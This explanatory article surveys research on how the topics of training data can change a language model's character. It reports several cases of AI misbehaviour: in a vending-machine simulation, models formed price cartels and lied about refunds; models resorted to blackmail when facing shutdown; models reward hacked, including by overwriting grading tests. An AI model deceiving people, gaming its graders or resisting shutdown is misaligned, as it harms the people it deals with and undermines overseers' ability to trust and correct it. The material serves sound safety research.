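# Auditing training data for subject matter that changes a language model's character

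## What this kind of audit looks for

An audit of subject matter tries to find out, before training, whether what a dataset is about would change a language model's general character, even when every item in it is acceptable on its own. Character here means tendencies, such as honesty, deference or hostility, that a model shows across many unrelated prompts. For example, the audit should flag sound advice on haggling if training on it would make a model less truthful about medicine or about its own work. Other checks on training data usually look for errors, duplicates and prohibited content.

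### The business training of Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has described a problem of roughly this kind in one of its released Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the preceding model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, meaning other AI programs that try to cheat or manipulate it. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8.

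The difference showed in Vending-Bench 2, a test built by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs found only price-fixing in Opus 4.8, and less of it than in the other three models.

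Removing the training lowered the model's final balance. Anthropic reports that the balance fell from $10,937 for Opus 4.7 to $2,992 for Opus 4.8 at the "Max" setting for reasoning effort, and from $7,971 to $5,787 at "High". The company attributes the decline to weaker negotiation and greater susceptibility to scammers. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high.

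Some of the drop probably has another cause. At Max, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning text as it did at High, so it ran out of working memory more often and had to compress its record of earlier events. Andon Labs suspects this made it forget things. But Opus 4.8 at High and Opus 4.7 at Max used similar amounts of reasoning, and their results still differ by about $5,150.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the topic of the training made Opus 4.7 less honest. The company referred to "training environments", which normally means tasks with a rule for scoring the model's attempts, but it published neither the tasks nor the rules. If the rules rewarded profit and bluffing raised profit, the training would have rewarded bluffing. Training on a card game could have done the same, so the cause may have been the scoring rather than the topic. Anthropic's phrase "contributed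 to" also leaves room for other causes. Opus 4.6 behaved in similar ways on the vending test, but Anthropic's account covers only Opus 4.7. It is also uncertain whether the dishonesty spread beyond commerce. Opus 4.8 scored better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of honesty in Anthropic's broad behavioural tests, but the two models differ in more than this one block of training.

Andon Labs reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, had partly gone back to deceptive tactics. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs leans towards the explanation that models misbehave when their training environment rewards them for it. The company tests finished models, so its results fit this conjecture about training but cannot confirm it.

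Anthropic's description of the case does not mention a dataset, what the training material looked like or when the problem was discovered. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes it as a business-skill dataset that looked like ordinary training data and was found, after deployment, to increase dishonesty. The case is good evidence that training for a narrow, respectable purpose can damage honesty in a production model, but weak evidence about the effects of subject matter.

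### Training data and its targets

An auditor can inspect different things in different kinds of data. The most important difference is what serves as the label or target, meaning the output that training imitates or rewards.

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. The model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The text needs no labels, because the correct answer is whatever token comes next. A court report on a fraud and a fraudster's boastful memoir therefore both supply correct answers for this prediction task.

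Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, commonly uses pairs of a prompt *x* and an example response *y*. Training raises the probability of the response given the prompt by reducing a quantity called the loss. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compute the loss only on the assistant's responses. For a single pair, it is the sum of −log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) over the tokens of the response. The model learns to produce the response when given the prompt, but does not learn to write the prompt. A topic can therefore enter the training data through the prompts, the responses, or both.

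A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one. Each label may be reasonable on its own, but across thousands of pairs the labels may mostly go to the same kind of answer, such as the more deferential one. An annotator who checks the pairs one at a time is unlikely to notice this pattern.

In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a task and a scoring rule but no answers. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Before training, an auditor can read the task and the scoring code but not the attempts the model will learn from, because the model has not written them yet.

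Developers do examine the text that models produce during training. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning, had another Claude model summarise and rate them, and found that in roughly 0.1% of episodes the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. The review in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covered about one and a half million episodes. Anthropic calls this a training data review, but it looks for bad behaviour that has already appeared during training, such as exploiting loopholes, fabricating results and arguing away constraints. A subject-matter audit would have to examine what the tasks were about and how practising them might change the model's character.

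### Measuring a shift in disposition

Suppose a developer wants to know what dataset D does to behaviour B, say, making false statements about work the model has done. The quantity of interest is a difference between two trained models:

shift in B = (rate of B after training on D) − (rate of B after training on C)

C is a matched control, a second dataset that differs from D only in the property under test, which here is the topic. Length, tone, correctness, format, authorship and training settings should be the same for both. The test prompts should be of many unrelated kinds and lie outside the topics of both datasets, or the audit will measure a skill rather than a disposition.

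An invented example shows what the control adds. A company fine-tunes one copy of a model on 2,000 honest conversations about negotiating prices (D) and another copy on 2,000 equally honest conversations about planning gardens (C). The same writers produced both sets in the same style. The company then gives both copies and the original model the same 1,000 prompts, none of which are about either subject.

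| Model (all figures invented) | Responses showing B | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| After gardens (C) | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| After negotiation (D) | 110 of 1,000 | 11% |

The before-and-after difference for the negotiation data is 9 percentage points. Three of those points also appear after training on gardens, so they probably come from fine-tuning in this style, regardless of subject. That leaves 6 points attributable to the subject, with a 95% interval of about 3.6 to 8.4 if the only uncertainty is in the sampled responses. But training is also random. If a second pair of runs with a different random seed gave 7% and 6%, the company would have much less reason to worry about negotiation.

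Published studies seldom use this exact comparison. Ye and colleagues count a dataset as producing a behaviour when the behaviour's rate after fine-tuning exceeds the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate before fine-tuning. This establishes that training on the dataset had an effect, but not which property of the dataset caused it.

Domingues and colleagues use matched controls for twelve of their thirteen fine-tuning datasets, keeping the prompts the same and replacing bad answers with good ones. This isolates the effect of the answers, whereas a subject-matter audit would need to isolate the effect of the topic. Still, across eight models, the copies trained on good answers showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour, so for those datasets the topic of the questions did little harm by itself. The researchers had chosen the datasets because their answers were known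 to cause problems, and they scored eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Such a test could miss a topic that made a model colder or more suspicious.

They also sort test questions into 15 subject categories and drop those that match the category of the training data, because a model that learned to give bad medical advice and then gives more of it has not changed in general character. They measure coherence and capability separately, since a model that fine-tuning has made less competent can produce false statements without having become more deceptive. Even with these precautions, a single overall score leaves out a lot, because models with nearly the same rate of broad misalignment differed sharply in which behaviours had changed.

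Researchers have hundreds of thousands of responses to score, so they use a judge model, a language model that grades each response against a written rubric. Ye and colleagues use a judge that scores each response 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 according to how clearly the behaviour appears. Domingues and colleagues use scores from 0 to 100 and average the shifts measured by two judges from different model families, because the choice of judge and cut-off can change the reported rate.

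The same logic could settle the question about Opus 4.7. Anthropic would need four training runs, two on business tasks and two on, say, engineering tasks. In each pair, lying could increase the reward in one run and would forfeit it in the other. If dishonesty rose only in the two runs where lying could increase the reward, the reward would be the cause. If it also rose in the business run where lying forfeited the reward, but not in the matching engineering run, the topic would have an effect of its own.

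### Topic, form and unreadable traces

A dataset can change a model's character by three routes, and they differ in how much of the cause a reader could see.

The topic is the most visible feature of the data. Anyone who opens a file of price negotiations can tell what it is about, and a program can sort millions of documents by subject. It is harder to foresee how a topic will change the model. Ye and colleagues list a known case in which a model trained on outdated bird names answered as though it lived in the nineteenth century. Someone reading that data would have had no particular reason to expect this effect.

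The form of the answers is how they respond, as opposed to what they are about. They may be curt or warm, hedged or certain, careful or careless. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow dataset such as insecure code leads to broadly harmful behaviour. The flaws there are in the answers, and a competent programmer could find them. Subtler patterns show only across many answers, as when ten thousand replies that never admit doubt teach a model to be overconfident. An auditor who sorts files by topic will miss such a pattern or blame the topic for it, for example when the negotiation data comes from brasher writers than the gardening data.

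Reading training data does not always reveal the traits it can pass on. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output, even from sequences of numbers, though nothing in the output refers to the trait. In such cases, an auditor can check which model wrote the data and what that model was like. This matters in practice because Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the training materials for Opus 4.8.

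One dataset can affect a model through all three routes at once. Business conversations written by a blunt and competitive model would combine a topic, a manner and possibly a hidden trace of the model that wrote them. If a model trained on them became less honest, deleting the conversations might fix the problem, but it wouldn't show which of the three had caused it, and the model would also lose the business skill.

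### Measurements inside the model

A model's internals may reveal problems that auditors miss when they read the data. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some properties of the text correspond roughly to directions in that space. To find a direction for flattery, a researcher can average the activations over flattering responses and subtract the average over plain ones. The flattery score of a new list of activations is how far it lies along that direction. When the property is a character trait, the direction is called a persona vector.

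A score of this kind shows only a correlation. Steering tests whether the direction affects behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it writes, or removes the direction from them, and watches what changes. Anthropic used steering to suppress the internal signs that Opus 4.8 was treating its situation as a test, and the model's behaviour changed only modestly.

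Warnings from any source need to be tested for accuracy. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a true case a higher score than a false one. In an invented example, three datasets that shift a model's honesty receive risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two harmless datasets receive 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful dataset has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless dataset, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

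AUROC does not reflect how rare harmful datasets are. If 10 datasets in 1,000 would shift a model's character, a predictor with an AUROC of about 0.9 might, at a reasonable cut-off, flag 9 of them along with 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Eleven of every twelve flagged datasets would then be harmless.

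## How the topics of pretraining text shape later behaviour

There is little an auditor can check item by item in a pretraining corpus, because it can run to hundreds of billions of tokens and has no written answers that could be wrong. But it contains a lot of text about how AI systems behave, a subject that bears directly on a model's character. Novels, films, news stories and research papers describe machines that deceive people, seize power or resist shutdown. A model may learn from this text what an AI typically does, and then do the same when a developer tells it that it is an AI. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

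### How a description could become a behaviour

Suppose a corpus contains the sentence "When the engineers moved to shut the system down, it copied itself to another server." Pretraining uses no labels, so the model learns to predict the second half of the sentence from the first, whether the source is a thriller, a news report or a paper warning against that outcome.

A pattern in stories about other machines affects a model's character only if it carries over to the model's own answers. This is called out-of-context learning, in which a model absorbs statements during training and applies them later, when the prompt doesn't repeat them. A prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" resembles passages about AI systems, so it can trigger the expectations the model learned from those passages.

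A simplified way to write this treats the model as choosing among kinds of character:

*p*(action | prompt) = Σ *p*(character | prompt) × *p*(action | character, prompt)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model associates the words "AI assistant" with a loyal machine with probability 0.6 and a rebellious one with probability 0.4. The loyal machine would sabotage its own shutdown 5% of the time and the rebellious one 80%. The model then chooses sabotage with probability 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.35. If extra stories about loyal machines shift the probabilities of the two characters to 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of sabotage falls to 0.125, even though the model has learned nothing new about how either character would behave.

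### The alignment pretraining study

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by pretraining models on corpora that differed in their content about AI. The models were small by current standards, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of general web text. A shorter stage called midtraining followed, with 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents and some multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the test format.

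The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to its own values. The misaligned option always brings some advantage, such as survival, resources or less oversight. A model's misalignment score is the share of questions on which it picks the misaligned option, averaged over four wordings and both orders of the answers.

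The researchers then used other language models to write documents based on the 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts. For each question, they produced about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents were research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots, and they explained why the AI rejected the alternative. The full set contained almost 15 million documents, or about 11 billion tokens. The team produced none for the 1,503 textbook questions, so those questions test whether an effect carries over to new scenarios.

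The study produced four main models. The baseline was trained on ordinary web text with its natural share of writing about AI, and began as a model from an earlier project on keeping dangerous knowledge out of training data. Two others were trained on the same text plus documents about misaligned AI for one and aligned AI for the other. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both training stages. The fourth was trained on a corpus from which a keyword filter had removed most text about AI. The filter rejected any document containing terms such as "OpenAI", "large language models" or "HAL 9000", and any document that mentioned an AI or robot together with a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including plenty of neutral reporting and technical writing, which the team replaced by repeating documents from the rest.

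The team also trained versions with the added documents included only during midtraining. All the models then went through the same post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. It consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million example conversations and further training on more than 250,000 preference pairs.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training |
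|---|---|---|---|
| Natural share (baseline) | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |

The last column gives scores under a prompt that calls the model a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

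Adding favourable documents worked much better than removing AI text. Adding them cut the score from 45% to 9%, and the score also improved on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained with favourable documents throughout still scored 25 points below the baseline, compared with 36 points before post-training.

The unfavourable documents had a less consistent effect. Adding them throughout training raised the score by 6 points on the article questions but did not change it on the textbook questions. After post-training, that model scored 13 points below the baseline. Only the models trained on the unfavourable documents late kept a raised score. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress, but they have no firm explanation.

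It is hard to forecast harm by counting documents. The model with unfavourable text throughout was trained on the same midtraining documents as the late-exposure model, plus ten times as many before that, yet it was less misaligned both before and after post-training.

Capability fell slightly. Across seven standard benchmarks, the post-trained baseline averaged 49%, compared with 45% for the model with favourable text throughout and 47% for the one that had it only in midtraining. The model with unfavourable text throughout averaged 46%, so the loss probably comes from adding so much synthetic text, regardless of how the AI in it behaves. Because each model took about 20,000 GPU hours to train, the team trained only one per condition, so a difference of a point or two could be chance.

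### Reading the scores

Random guessing on a test with two options gives 50%, so the baseline's 45% means the model had barely any preference, not that it would betray its developers almost half the time. The 51% after adding unfavourable text is also close to chance. Only the late-exposure models, at 67% or more, chose the misaligned option clearly more often than chance.

The benefit of filtering is uncertain for a related reason. Tice and colleagues report that the baseline was the most likely of their models to favour an answer because of its position. Averaging over both answer orders pulls such a model's score towards 50%, whatever its values. Some of the gap between 45% and 31% may therefore come from this bias rather than from stories about dangerous machines.

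The favourable documents also resembled the test. Scores improved far less when the team instead added fiction with a kindly AI companion, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*. The textbook questions were new, but Claude Opus 4.5 had written them in the same style and about similar risks.

The models also showed little sign of a change in general character. On a separate personality test, traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness hardly differed between the models, and post-training removed most of the differences in traits such as narcissism. The favourable documents did not protect a model against emergent misalignment either. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all four main models gave broadly harmful answers. Their scores on the two-option test also rose sharply, which is some evidence that the test is valid.

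The aligned and misaligned documents are close to matched controls. The same models wrote both sets, on the same topic and in the same range of formats, but the AI behaves differently in each. The 42-point gap between the models trained on them is therefore an effect of how the text portrays AI. A program that sorted documents by topic would not separate the two sets.

### Documents about cheating

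An earlier experiment at Anthropic separated topic from portrayal in much the same way. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued training pretrained models on one of two sets of synthetic documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set (150 million tokens) described a fictional world in which Claude often reward hacks, and the other (92 million tokens) described a world in which it never does. Both sets used words about rewards and machine learning at similar rates, and neither contained an example of reward hacking itself.

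In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the "often" documents and fell to 3.5% after training on the "never" documents. A separate model in Anthropic's small Haiku class showed the same pattern. The "often" documents did not raise the rate in one smaller model, and the "never" documents did not lower it in another.

One result looks like an effect of the topic itself. Before the extra training, the largest model reasoned about maximising its reward in 0.5% of its written deliberations. This rose to 7.3% after training on documents about a cheating Claude, but also to 2.2% after training on documents about an honest one. Hu and colleagues think the second increase happened because some of the honest documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward, which a reviewer would probably have approved.

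Realistic post-training removed the worst effects. After minimal reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, the model trained on pro-hacking documents tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09% of cases, against 0.02% for the model trained without documents. After any of the fuller methods, the rate was zero or close to it. Weaker effects sometimes survived, such as a greater tendency to echo a user's politics. In a follow-up experiment, the team suppressed the reward-seeking with fine-tuning and then trained the models on tasks that encouraged hacking. The models that had started with pro-hacking documents became more reward-seeking than the others, so a model that shows no problem after post-training can still respond differently to later training.

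Associations from pretraining may also affect how much one kind of misconduct leads to others. Anthropic researchers quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) suggest that models learn from ordinary text that reward hacking goes along with other misconduct. When one line in the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, wider misalignment fell by 75–90%, even though the models still hacked more than 99% of the time. This comparison changed only the prompt, not the pretraining text, so it supports the suggestion only indirectly.

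### Low-quality social media text

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 1.2 million tokens of either junk or control posts from Twitter/X, then repeated a short round of instruction tuning. They defined junk in two ways. The first definition classed short, very popular posts as junk and long posts with no likes, replies or reposts as controls. For the second, a language model sorted posts by quality and marked down conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and clickbait.

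The first kind of junk did the most damage. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on it answered 57% of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 72% after training on control posts. Its score for compliance with harmful requests rose from 68 to 89, and its score for psychopathy, measured with multiple-choice scenarios, rose from 40 to 76. The psychopathy score did not rise steadily with the share of junk. With half junk and half control posts, it was 29, lower than with no junk.

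The control posts also had a large effect. The model's psychopathy score rose from 2 before any of this training to 76 after training on junk, but at least 38 points of that rise were not specific to junk. Comparing only those two scores would have made the whole rise look like an effect of popular short posts.

The second definition is closer to subject matter, although it mixes topic with style, and its effects were mostly weaker. The compliance score rose only from 84 to 84.4, while the score on a second safety test rose by 8 points. When Xing and colleagues separated length from popularity in the first definition, they found that length alone raised the compliance score by 29 points and popularity alone by 6. Popularity mattered more for reasoning. An auditor who read the posts for their topics would therefore have missed their short length, which was the strongest warning sign for safety.

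More training repaired only part of the damage. Even with ten times as much instruction data as before, nearly five times the volume of the junk, compliance with harmful requests was still 17 points worse than in the original model. The study covered only small models and a single platform, and the researchers present it as a pilot.

### Larger models and production use

Since early 2026, two leading AI companies have tested training their own models on favourable documents, with different results. In March, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens of the favourable documents from the alignment pretraining study, a second on the same amount of the unfavourable ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning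 on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

On the original two-option questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. That order did not hold on other tests. In conversations, the copies with either kind of document usually behaved at least as well as the copy without documents. The copy with favourable documents did better on a blackmail scenario, but the copy with unfavourable documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the copies worked as agents on longer tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

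OpenAI tentatively suggests that reading about misconduct of either kind makes the subject more salient to the model, so that later training can teach good behaviour more efficiently. If so, the topic itself has a helpful effect, and the picture of a model choosing among characters is incomplete, because on that picture stories about villains should make behaviour worse. But the third copy of the model had no extra documents, so the benefit may have come simply from more text. Training a fourth copy on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would have shown whether the topic mattered.

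Anthropic has had better results and uses the method in its products. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test, in which an AI learns that it faces shutdown and that an engineer involved is having an affair. They concluded that the safety training, mostly ordinary chat, had not prepared the models for situations with tools and a dramatic plot, so the models relied on what pretraining had taught them about AI characters. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a related scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

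To reduce blackmail, researchers trained the pretrained model on documents about Claude's constitution, which states the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI characters who behave well. A large set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and many described only a difficult conversation. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used the techniques from this work on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but it changed other parts of safety training too, so we can't tell from those models how much the documents contribute.

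The success of Anthropic's stories seems inconsistent with the failure of fiction in the alignment pretraining study. Tice and colleagues note that their novels were mostly plot and scenery, and that the AI was often a minor character. Anthropic's stories narrated the AI's reasons and state of mind, and Anthropic's models were more capable. Either difference could explain why the results differ, but nobody has tested them separately.

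Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as tracing the blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The published experiments don't establish that. They show that adding good stories reduces the behaviour, which could happen even if text about evil AI hadn't caused it. A direct test would remove text that portrays AI as evil from the corpus and train the model again. The filtered model in the alignment pretraining study comes closest to this test, but its result is open to the doubts about answer position.

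### How later training changes the outcome

The same method can instil values that have little to do with AI risk. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 synthetic reports and policy papers. These documents described competent institutions taking animal welfare into account and linked it with helpful and honest AI, but contained no instructions to care about animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. Its responses also became more compassionate towards people, whom the documents did not discuss. The documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers, which may explain part of the advantage. The advantage disappeared after instruction tuning on 5,000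 unrelated examples.

In other cases, the documents determine what a model learns from its later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents and then fine-tuned both on the same data. The models adopted different values, which an auditor could not have predicted from the fine-tuning data alone.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how robustly training documents shape later behaviour, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter of fair allocation, and another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in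 which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the other set chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Then they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model's rate fell to 46%. The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. When fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, the largest model applied the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the charter. Most of these figures come from a single training run in an artificial setting, and Baines and colleagues expect that AI companies have better training methods than theirs.

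Differences in later training may explain why these findings differ from Anthropic's. The reinforcement learning in Anthropic's persistence test aimed at harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's later training pushed in neither direction, and most of the effect faded. In the trading world, a small part of the later data pushed the opposite way, and the effect reversed. The influence of a pretraining topic therefore seems to depend heavily on later training, which an auditor of the pretraining corpus may not know about.

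Asking the finished model about its values would not be a sufficient check either. The charter model with the 164 contrary examples still sent the cheapest crew, even though its answers in conversation showed about as much knowledge and endorsement of the charter as those of the version without them.

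## Fine-tuning topics that change behaviour far outside the topic

Fine-tuning can change a model's character even when the data, unlike stories about rebellious machines, has no obvious bearing on how an AI system behaves. Examples include Python code, cooking questions and the names of birds. These datasets usually hold a few thousand examples, so researchers can alter one property at a time and retrain the model. They often find that the topic matters less than other properties of the data.

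### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues recount that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

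Two controls narrowed down the cause. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so programming as a topic was not enough. In the other control, the answers still contained insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that a model trained this way doesn't become broadly misaligned either. The effect of the insecure code therefore depended on the request that came before it. An auditor who checked only the answers, or only the subject of each conversation, could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

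Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and tested whether it was specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Models trained on correct answers stayed aligned, while those trained on wrong answers became misaligned to a similar degree in every field. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for instance, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

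The OpenAI team got the same effect from reinforcement learning. The reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded the inaccurate ones. Hidden traces in text written by another model therefore can't fully explain the effect.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the code experiment in four models. A judge model scored answers to the original study's eight open-ended questions from 0 (least aligned) to 100 (most aligned).

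| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code did not lower the scores of the two OpenAI models, but it lowered Qwen3's by 11 points, about a third of the 32 points that model lost after fine-tuning on insecure code.

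### Outdated bird names and unpopular tastes

The code experiment trained the model on defective answers. In December 2025, Betley and another group of colleagues described a wider family of effects, which they called "weird generalization", that can occur even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In the best-known case, a model trained on outdated bird names answered as if it were the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues mention that it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct only between 1876 and 1889.

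The data was about birds, but its distinctive feature was its old vocabulary. To tell whether the topic or the vocabulary changed the model's behaviour, an auditor needs to test data with modern names for the same birds, and data with archaic names for other things, such as diseases or towns. A warning about "ornithology" would be useless if old-fashioned language of any kind caused the change.

This case also shows that a general change in character need not make a model morally worse. The bird-name model would probably pass a test for hostility or dishonesty, although its answers about medicine or law might be more than a century out of date.

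In 2025, Anders Woodruff fine-tuned models on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the models became broadly misaligned. A check for errors would pass every item in such a dataset, because a taste in music can't be incorrect. The subject probably didn't cause the misalignment here either, since a reader would notice that the answers were perverse before noticing that they were about music.

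### Tracing bad characters back to web text

If a model learned what a villain is like from pretraining text on a particular topic, training it further on that topic might make it act like a villain. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers first fine-tuned copies of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and other copies on good advice in the same fields. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for those trained on good advice. To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations into many thousands of features, each active on only some text and often with a recognisable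 meaning. In the misaligned copies, features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions had become more active, while features for refusals and for the model's identity as an assistant had become less active.

The researchers then chose 126 promising features and boosted them one at a time in the well-behaved copies. About a fifth caused misalignment. The strongest, in the model Gemma 3 27B, led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than any of the harmful datasets did. Features picked at random from those that had changed most almost never had this effect.

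Next, the team searched a million web pages for the text that activated 23 of these features most strongly. They found fan-site descriptions of dark characters, accounts of domination and coercion, and sarcastic opinion pieces on many subjects. The pages came from a public corpus because the companies behind the four models have not released their pretraining data. The search therefore shows what kind of text activates the features but can't identify the text that created them.

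Finally, the researchers fine-tuned models on the pages they had found. In one version, they cleaned up each page, kept its wording and tone, and paired it with a suitable prompt. In another, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new question and answer, using the page only as inspiration. They also made questions and answers inspired by random web pages. The table gives the share of misaligned answers at the highest learning rate they tried.

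| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages that activate a harmful feature | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Model-written answers inspired by those pages | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Model-written answers inspired by random pages | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The human-written pages caused little misalignment, and even the low figures in the first row overstate the effect. At that learning rate, 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's were incoherent. With gentler training on 500 pages, both models stayed mostly coherent and gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

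Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content of the pages accounts for most of the effect of the model-written answers. This is true of Gemma 3, where pages about villains and domination added 6.4 points to the 4.0 that random pages produced, but in Gemma 2 they added only 2.5 points to 3.8. Across the models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the selected pages as with random ones. So the content has its own effect, but it needs the right form. The selected pages also differed from the random ones in more than topic, because the team had used language models to pick out the most misaligned examples.

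### The form of the answers

Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the model-written answers worked because they read like an assistant's replies or because a language model had written them. They also knew of nobody who had produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written data.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had reported such a case two months earlier. They trained one model on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum and another on the most downvoted. Both became broadly misaligned, the second more so. Forum answers are human-written, but they answer questions, unlike web pages about fictional villains. This favours the explanation that the form of a reply matters, although the two experiments also used different models and subjects. The harm from upvoted answers is harder to explain. Wang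 and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned within ten steps of training on harmless human-written data. Training a model away from its usual way of writing may cause some of the damage.

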